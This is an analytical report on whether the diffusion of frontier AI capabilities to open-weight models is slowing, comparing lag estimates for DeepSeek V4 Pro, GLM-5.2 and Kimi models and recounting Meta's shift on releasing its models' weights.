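# Signals that the diffusion of frontier AI capabilities is slowing

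## What diffusion means and what would count as slowing

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developers who had it first to others who can run, modify or build it themselves. A few companies with very large computing budgets, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tend to reach new capabilities first. Other developers then reproduce those capabilities, and some publish their models for anyone to download. Diffusion slows when reproduction and release take longer than they used to.

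### Models, weights and the lag

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and it loses that status as better models appear. Developers can keep their best models private, so the best models available to the public (the *released frontier*) may be less capable than the actual frontier.

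Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. They are in the position of diners at a restaurant, who get the dish and never see the kitchen. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. That is closer to buying a car: the owner can drive it, take it apart and modify it without a plan of the factory. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. (Their guide is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.)

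The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. OpenAI released its closed model GPT-4o in May 2024. By December, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched it, scoring 94.1 points against 95.5 on a composite from the research firm SemiAnalysis, a lag of about seven months. More recent estimates vary with the measure used. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of four months for early 2026, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only "less than one year".

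*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives a guess of ten times as much for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Models such as o1 and R1 write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The developer may show this text, summarize it or hide it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

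### Why capabilities spread

The simplest reason is that training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a small formal model of the process. A developer invests *i* dollars. The hardware of the day, H, turns the money into a number of operations, and the algorithms of the day, A, turn the operations into performance *p*:

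*p* = A(H(*i*))

Chips and algorithms improve each year, so a fixed level of performance takes less money to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance, and this performance effect helps the leaders too. The largest investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual, but by then the largest investor has something better. Capabilities can therefore spread steadily while the same few developers stay ahead.

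The model can also be extended to estimate roughly how long a follower must wait. Suppose the leader spends R times as much as a follower whose budget stays constant, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after log R / log g years. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware price performance about every two years and, for image recognition, a halving of the compute needed every nine months. Together these make g about 3.6. Epoch AI uses a tenfold compute gap between frontier companies and many Chinese and open-model developers. With R at 10, the wait is about 22 months.

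Measured lags are much shorter than that. The comparison is loose, because progress in image recognition before 2023 may be a poor guide to language models today, and because a company's whole compute budget differs from the cost of one training run. Still, it suggests that much of the followers' speed comes from something besides cheaper training, most likely borrowing from the leaders. If so, the lag could grow because the spending gap widened, efficiency gains slowed, or borrowing became harder.

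### What a follower needs

A developer that wants to catch up, and to pass the result on, needs ideas, training data, chips, money and the freedom to publish.

Ideas are the hardest of these to restrict, even though frontier developers have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about them for GPT-4 in 2023. As a result, advances now spread through leaks, independent invention and people changing jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI cites this case but doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because the leaders also read the followers' papers.

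Training data includes the outputs of other models, and it is mostly followers who train on the outputs of leaders. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that this practice, known as distillation, can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It works only while the follower can query the stronger model. Even then, a model typically needs its own large-scale RL to reason well across many kinds of task.

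Companies need chips for much more than the final training run. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, including the Chinese followers MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Even a follower that knew a rival's recipe on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival kept advancing. Companies also need money to buy chips and hire people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, after adjusting for purchasing power. Money and chips are separate needs because a government may forbid anyone to sell the best chips to a company that can afford them.

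Freedom to publish covers both permission and willingness. A developer can match the frontier but keep its weights private, for commercial reasons or because a law requires it. The lag then grows even though the follower has lost no ability. Companies change their minds about this quite often, and in both directions. For example, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

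Most of the recent developments that might slow diffusion act on one or two of these needs.

| Development | Need it bears on |
|---|---|
| Meta's change of course on open weights | Freedom to publish |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Chinese models with late weights or missing skills | Freedom to publish |
| Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public | Training data, ideas |
| Claude's hidden reasoning | Training data |
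| The US advisory of September 2026 and bans on distillation | Training data |
| US export controls on chips | Chips |
| The rising cost of reinforcement learning | Chips, money |
| The falling price of a fixed capability | Money |
| US and Chinese government limits on model weights | Freedom to publish |

The argument over whether DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was two or eight months behind the frontier is about how to measure the lag, so it belongs to none of these rows.

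### Access and possession

Millions of people can use a capability that only its developer holds. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for everyone to comply, although Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

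An owner can also choose to withdraw a service. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated August 28, gave notice that the company would end the contract under which Cursor, a programming tool, offered OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. It said it was ending the contract because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

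The host of a model can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the host loses each of these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded the weights. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Because the host of a paid service keeps this control, such a service does not count as diffusion in the sense used here, however cheap and popular it is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises countries that depend on foreign AI companies to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, instead of trusting that a download site will stay available.

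Using an open-weight model depends on having the capacity to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a model with heavy computing demands may be out of reach for many researchers even if its weights are open, and Tse and colleagues say that serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial compute and expertise. A small firm will probably rent even an open-weight model from a hosting company. But it can change hosts or buy its own machines later, and the original developer can't shut the model off everywhere it runs.

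### Diffusion and concentrated power

People who worry that a few companies or governments could monopolize AI watch diffusion because a capability is harder to ration or withhold when many hold it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, argues that open weights create competition, which keeps the gains of AI from collecting in a few hands. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that open weights can help AI spread to those shut out of frontier computing.

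Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this. In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published, he agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. But Fortune (2026) reports his reservation that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes compute. The performance effect is another reason they may not fully address it. Diffusion gives followers the capabilities that leaders had some months ago, and where the prize goes to whoever is slightly better, as in algorithmic trading, a lead of a few months may be enough. A short lag therefore limits anyone's monopoly of a particular capability much more than it limits the advantage of being ahead.

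Diffusion keeps useful abilities from being monopolized, but it also puts dangerous ones into more hands. In his reply, Amodei doubts that wide access always favors defenders. He gives the example of biology, where an attack might come together quickly and the defense take years. Both those who welcome faster diffusion and those who fear it therefore have reason to want early notice of a change in its pace.

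### Four tests of a signal

Slowing is hard to detect early from the lag itself, because the lag behind a closed model can't be fully measured until an open-weight model matches it. Short-term changes can also mislead. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and the others work out the advance, copy it and close in, so a gap that opens for one season may not indicate slowing. Diffusion counts as slowing only if lags grow across several models in a row.

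An *early signal* is a trend that should change before the lag does. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) tracked exports, exchange rates and other series, and treated any that crossed a set threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might come within 24 months. Training slides on intelligence analysis by Pherson Associates (2012) describe a good indicator as observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Four tests cover most of what an indicator of AI diffusion needs, and an invented example shows how they work. Suppose an institute counts the pages of technical detail released with each new frontier model and, whenever the count falls by half, predicts that the lag will grow within twelve months.

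Outsiders can observe this trend because anyone can count pages. A company's private decision to share less with visiting academics might matter more, but nobody outside the company would see it.

Publishing fewer details can lengthen the lag because followers have to run more experiments, which take chips and time. The link is imperfect, though. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of the unpublished details with them, and a report may be short simply because the model contains little that is new. In that second case, the fall in the count isn't evidence of secrecy. The word "unique" on the analysts' list guards against this kind of ambiguity.

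An early signal has to change before the lag between leading models and their followers does. The page count passes this test because it changes on release day, months before any follower could match the model. A chart of open and closed models' test scores would fail, however useful it was, because it measures the lag itself.

The remaining test is how often the signal gives *false alarms*, pointing to slower diffusion when the lag does not then grow. Say the institute has raised five alarms, and the lag grew within a year after two of them. Whether that record is good depends on how often the lag grows anyway. The page count would have no predictive value if the lag grew in two out of every five twelve-month periods, but the same record would be fairly good if it grew in only one out of twenty. The
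 threshold also matters, because an alarm set at a ten percent fall would go off constantly, while one set at ninety percent might miss every real slowdown. *Leading indicators of currency crises* sets thresholds that balance these two errors, which requires data on a fair number of past crises. Open-weight models have been close to the frontier for only a few years, so most trends would have produced five or fewer alarms to date, true and false together. Until there are more, the case for a signal has to rest mainly on its mechanism.

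## DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the gap at 2.2 months, the smallest among 23 models that were each the leading open-weight model at release.

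The two estimates differ because yaroslavvb matched V4 Pro to one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on February 17, 2026, and CAISI matched it to another, OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. Slower diffusion might first appear as a month or two of extra lag, which a six-month disagreement between estimates would hide.

### The choice of tests

The 2.2-month figure comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests and combines the results into one score. The tests include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. An open-weight model's lag is how long before its release a closed model first matched or beat its score.

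By this rule, Sonnet 4.6 was the first closed model in the data to reach V4 Pro's score. Claude Opus 4.6 came out twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, so either it scored lower than V4 Pro or it isn't in the data. DeepSeek's own published results also put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old at the time.

CAISI committed in advance to nine tests in five subject areas, so it could not pick tests by their results. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro.

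| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
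| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the lower six tests, V4 Pro averages 88 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. Judged by those rows alone, V4 Pro would be less than three months behind. Most of the evidence for a long lag comes from the top three tests, where V4 Pro averages 41 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56.

DeepSeek's technical report covers none of those three benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

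### From scores to months

Turning nine percentages into one level of capability takes a statistical model, and CAISI borrowed one from the design of school exams. Suppose one student scores 60 percent on a hard paper and another scores 80 percent on an easy one. The percentages alone can't settle who is better. *Item response theory* estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student at the same time, from the record of who got what right. Here the students are AI models and the questions are test tasks. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

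*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises toward certainty as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4 Pro's 95 percent interval is 28 points either way, so random error in the scores is unlikely to explain the gap.

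The last step is to plot ability against release date and fit one straight line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines, roughly eight months, is the lag.

Two features of the calculation give the hard tests extra influence. First, each subject area counts equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test in its area, has more weight than any one of the three mathematics tests. Second, a task that nearly every model solves does little to distinguish their abilities. In this kind of statistical model, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and about 0.04 when *p* is 96 percent.

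That seems a reasonable way to treat easy tests. On PUMaC 2024, a high-school mathematics contest, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini, a much smaller model, scored 93. Scores this close to the maximum can't show which model is ahead. SemiAnalysis says every test suits only one era, because developers improve on it until it no longer separates their models, and then everyone moves to a new one. Its analysts therefore use separate tests for three eras, with grade-school mathematics in the first, competition mathematics in the second, and long software and research tasks in the third.

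The opposite problem arises when tests are too hard for the models being compared. The Intelligence Index applies current tests to every model back to 2023, and the oldest ones score so low that their order is partly noise. yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini, a small model, because the index ranked it above clearly stronger open-weight models.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train toward a public test, either deliberately or by leaving its questions in their training data, which is harder to do with a private test. If open-weight developers train toward public tests more than closed ones do, those tests will make the lag look shorter than it is.

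One way to check is the threshold-crossing method, which works on each test separately:

1. Mark score thresholds on the test, usually every five percentage points.
2. Start a clock on the day the first closed model crosses a threshold.
3. Stop it on the day the first open-weight model crosses the same threshold.
4. Discard the result if the test skipped a model that probably crossed first, and count a pair of models only once per test.

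OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

In 2026 analysts applied this to eight private and nine public tests, which gave them about 110 data points. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Much of the disagreement over V4 Pro fits that pattern, since the low estimate is based on well-known public tests and the high one relies more on tests that DeepSeek could not easily have trained for.

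R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, and that lag can be dated to either release. A *forward-looking* lag is dated to September 2024 and measures how long the best closed model at that time kept its lead. A *backward-looking* lag is dated to January 2025 and measures how old the gap was that the new open-weight model had just closed. Most people want the forward-looking figure for today, but it isn't known yet because open-weight models haven't caught up with the latest closed models. Averaging only the completed lags would favor quick catch-ups and make recent lags look short, so the analysts used the backward-looking lag.

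A single release can close several gaps of different ages, including old ones that nobody had got round to closing. For example, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, registered a lag of about ten months on one test, even though the model as a whole was not that far behind.

The analysts also listed several biases, most of which would exaggerate the lag. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because most testers try more closed models than open ones. Owners of private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use other hosting companies, whose copies of a model sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have helped its scores. But the analysts also speculated that the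 lag is longer on real work than on any test, because closed developers see more customers' problems and care less about test scores.

### Which closed model counts as the match

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many tests into one scale, much as CAISI does. In data Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2 points, GPT-5 150.0 and Sonnet 4.6 152.2. GPT-5 was the first closed model to score at least as high as V4 Pro, so the rule that gave a lag of 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index gives 8.5 months on the ECI.

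Epoch AI uses a more generous rule in its own estimates. For each day, it finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. To judge significance, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test scores. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

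Under this rule, V4 Pro's lag would probably be about five months instead of 8.5. GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3 points, led the closed models until November 18, 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived with 153.1. The uncertainty ranges of V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro do not quite overlap, so V4 Pro would probably count as level with the frontier up to the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The lag is shorter because the rule treats small deficits as ties and counts from the day the matched leader lost its lead, instead of the day a matching model first appeared.

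Forgiving small deficits perversely favors models with fewer test results, because their wider uncertainty ranges make it easier for them to count as a match.

Comparing V4 Pro with the most recent model of equal ability would make the lag look even shorter, but it wouldn't show how long the capability took to spread. CAISI and Epoch AI both put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 mini, which came out only 38 days earlier but is a small, cheap model well below OpenAI's best.

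The rule also explains an apparent contradiction in the published averages. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months and an average deficit of 8 ECI points. The closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points should take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The four-month average does not fit that, but it rises to six months if an open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it replaces. That removes most of the discrepancy, and the remaining month could easily come from the frontier advancing in jumps rather than steadily. Epoch AI illustrates an 8-point gap with the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure therefore means only that nobody can reliably distinguish the best open-weight model from the closed model that led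 four months earlier on the available data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches it to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read the same results as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of five to eight and a half months.

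### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI is a US government body assessing a Chinese model, so readers may suspect it of choosing tests that favor American models. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which answers the first worry fairly well, though it could have committed to tests that favor one side. The ECI is better evidence because CAISI had no part in choosing its tests. It also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, so the eight-month estimate doesn't depend on trusting PortBench.

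Another objection concerns CAISI's testing method. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns ARC-AGI-2, gives Opus 4.6 about 69 percent and GPT-5.5 85 percent, while CAISI gives them 63 and 79. CAISI says the scores differ because it averages over tasks, while the foundation combines scores differently. CAISI used its own method for all three models, so their ranking should hold. But comparing its 46 percent for V4 Pro with the foundation's scores for the closed models would overstate the lag.

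CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, also tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI attributes this to differences in prompts, in the software that lets a model act, and in the limit on how much text a model may process. It set the same limits for every model, which is fair in one sense. But V4 Pro is cheap to run, so at equal cost it could have made more or longer attempts and might have scored higher.

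V4 Pro's 32 percent on the hacking puzzles is probably the least reliable result in the evaluation, because CAISI ran only a sample of the puzzles and estimated the rest with the statistical model. The puzzles were also the only cybersecurity test among the nine, and cybersecurity counts as much as all of mathematics.

Poor hosting probably didn't cause the low scores. CAISI ran the weights on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

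### The same dispute over GLM-5.2

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release and rated its overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of two months or less.

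The estimates for both models are below. The ECI row comes from applying the "first closed model to score as high" rule to Epoch AI's September data.

| Measure | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI, CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |
| ECI, strict rule (Epoch AI) | 8.5 months | 7 months |
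| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |

The rows differ in the direction of change as well as the size. Between April and June, the lag grew by more than a month on the Intelligence Index but shrank on the ECI and in both governments' tests. Someone following only one measure could have reported that diffusion was speeding up or slowing down, depending on the measure.

Some of the fall from eight months to six probably comes from a change of tests. The July suite no longer included ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed similarly on the tests they both took. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 leads V4 Pro by 7 points on the hacking puzzles, trails it by 2 on PortBench, and is within about 2 points of it on the other six. If two equally capable models are released 53 days apart, the later one should be 53 days further behind the frontier,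 but GLM-5.2's measured lag was two months shorter than V4 Pro's.

The July evaluation also shows how much small testing choices affect results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. CAISI also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which normally block some requests, so its comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

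### Cyber skills

Hacking ability is the one area where several groups have measured the lag repeatedly. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. AISI also runs longer exercises in which a model must break into a simulated company network. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse on that exercise than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never led on cyber skills. AISI summarized these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested from January to September 2025. It considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall from poor planning as easily as from a lack of hacking skill.

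AISI warned that the narrowing might not last. In April 2026, two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's then-unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

The first evidence came in July, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while those US models did so on about 20. The institutes did not give a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 had a wide margin of error because it was based only on that set of vulnerabilities.

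In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a cyber version of the ECI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on three new simulated networks, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concluded that the gap of 4 to 7 months had broadly held. This is fairly good evidence against a slowdown in the diffusion of cyber capabilities, since the spring jumps had given closed models an unusually large lead.

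### Whether the lag has grown

The main estimates, in order of publication, use at least five different methods.

| Published | Source | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | General ability, V4 Pro |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | General ability, January to May 2026 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | 6 months | General ability, GLM-5.2 |
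| July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months | Cyber skills |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | 4.8 to 6 months | Software and research tasks |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs |
| October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months | Cyber skills |

The rows measure different things, so larger numbers further down the column do not show a rise. Only estimates made in the same way can show a trend.

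Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but the change is within the noise. According to Epoch AI's notes, the October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. The average deficit also rose by less than the noise, from 7 points (interval 0 to 14) to 8 points (interval 7 to 11).

The October calculation also averaged over levels of ability reached since January 2023, while the May one averaged over days in 2026. Between the two, Epoch AI recalculated the index with more data, which changed its scale. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in October and less than 3 points apart by May. These differences would hide a true increase of half a month, and might hide one of a month and a half.

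The gap has also varied widely around the average. In mid-2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on the ECI, so the gap was zero for a few weeks.

SemiAnalysis sees a clear trend of open-weight models catching up faster, with the catch-up time halving in each era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the current era of models that act as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. But three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and measuring from GPT-5.2 shortens the catch-up time only from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving. The 8.5-month figure is also debatable. It uses an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, whereas the threshold-crossing analysts counted the original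 R1, from January, as a match on several tests.

Those analysts reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The agreement between two separate sets of tests supports this conclusion, but any trend measured from its lowest point can only rise. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaks at almost the same time, at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falls to between two and three and a half months. V3 and R1 came out only 25 days apart, so the two series move in opposite directions over nearly the same period.

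Using release dates adds another error that none of these methods removes. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to SemiAnalysis. If closed developers start holding finished models back longer, open-weight models will seem to catch up faster even if they haven't improved.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, has the newest figures. It uses another Artificial Analysis product, the Progress Index, which aims to keep one scale across the years. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

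| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall. The lag does not grow across the other four models, and it is shortest for the most recent. But these are only a handful of flagship releases. SemiAnalysis also points out that developers can build training tasks that closely resemble public tests, and the index shares this weakness. Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own composite, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

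Raschka also gives a second number for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew only because 29 days had passed. Counting only on release days would miss a complete stop in strong open-weight releases, because there would be no new points to plot. A daily count keeps rising until a better open-weight model appears. If none does, the count will pass six months at the start of March 2027, because Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level at the start of September 2026.

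## Meta's change of course on open weights

Meta was the leading American publisher of open weights until April 2026, when it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. This seemed likely to slow diffusion, because few companies can spend billions of dollars on a model, and Meta was the largest of those that released the weights. Four months later Meta was publishing weights again, but it has kept its strongest models closed.

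### From Llama to Muse

Meta began its Llama series of open-weight models in February 2023. On July 23, 2024, it published Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best closed models for a few weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the policy the same day in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024), arguing that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* also quotes a business reason, that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor that could restrict what it built.

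The commitment weakened well before Muse. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to accusations that Meta had manipulated its test results, which a Meta executive denied. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He gave safety as the reason, saying that AI beyond human ability would bring new risks. Commercial reasons probably also mattered, since Llama had lost ground and a company can charge for a closed model.

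Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the launch of Muse Spark as a closed model a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. But Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would later include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
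|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| By August 10 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 | Open |

Meta has published Muse weights twice. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model for laptops, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark. Hugging Face (2026), the main download site for open models, lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It still runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

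Muse Spark 1.2 came out after July 9, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as Meta's most advanced model on the market on August 10. Meta therefore released its weights 66 to 98 days after the closed version. By then Meta had two newer generations. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. According to *Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for future model releases and to review whether each release meets them.

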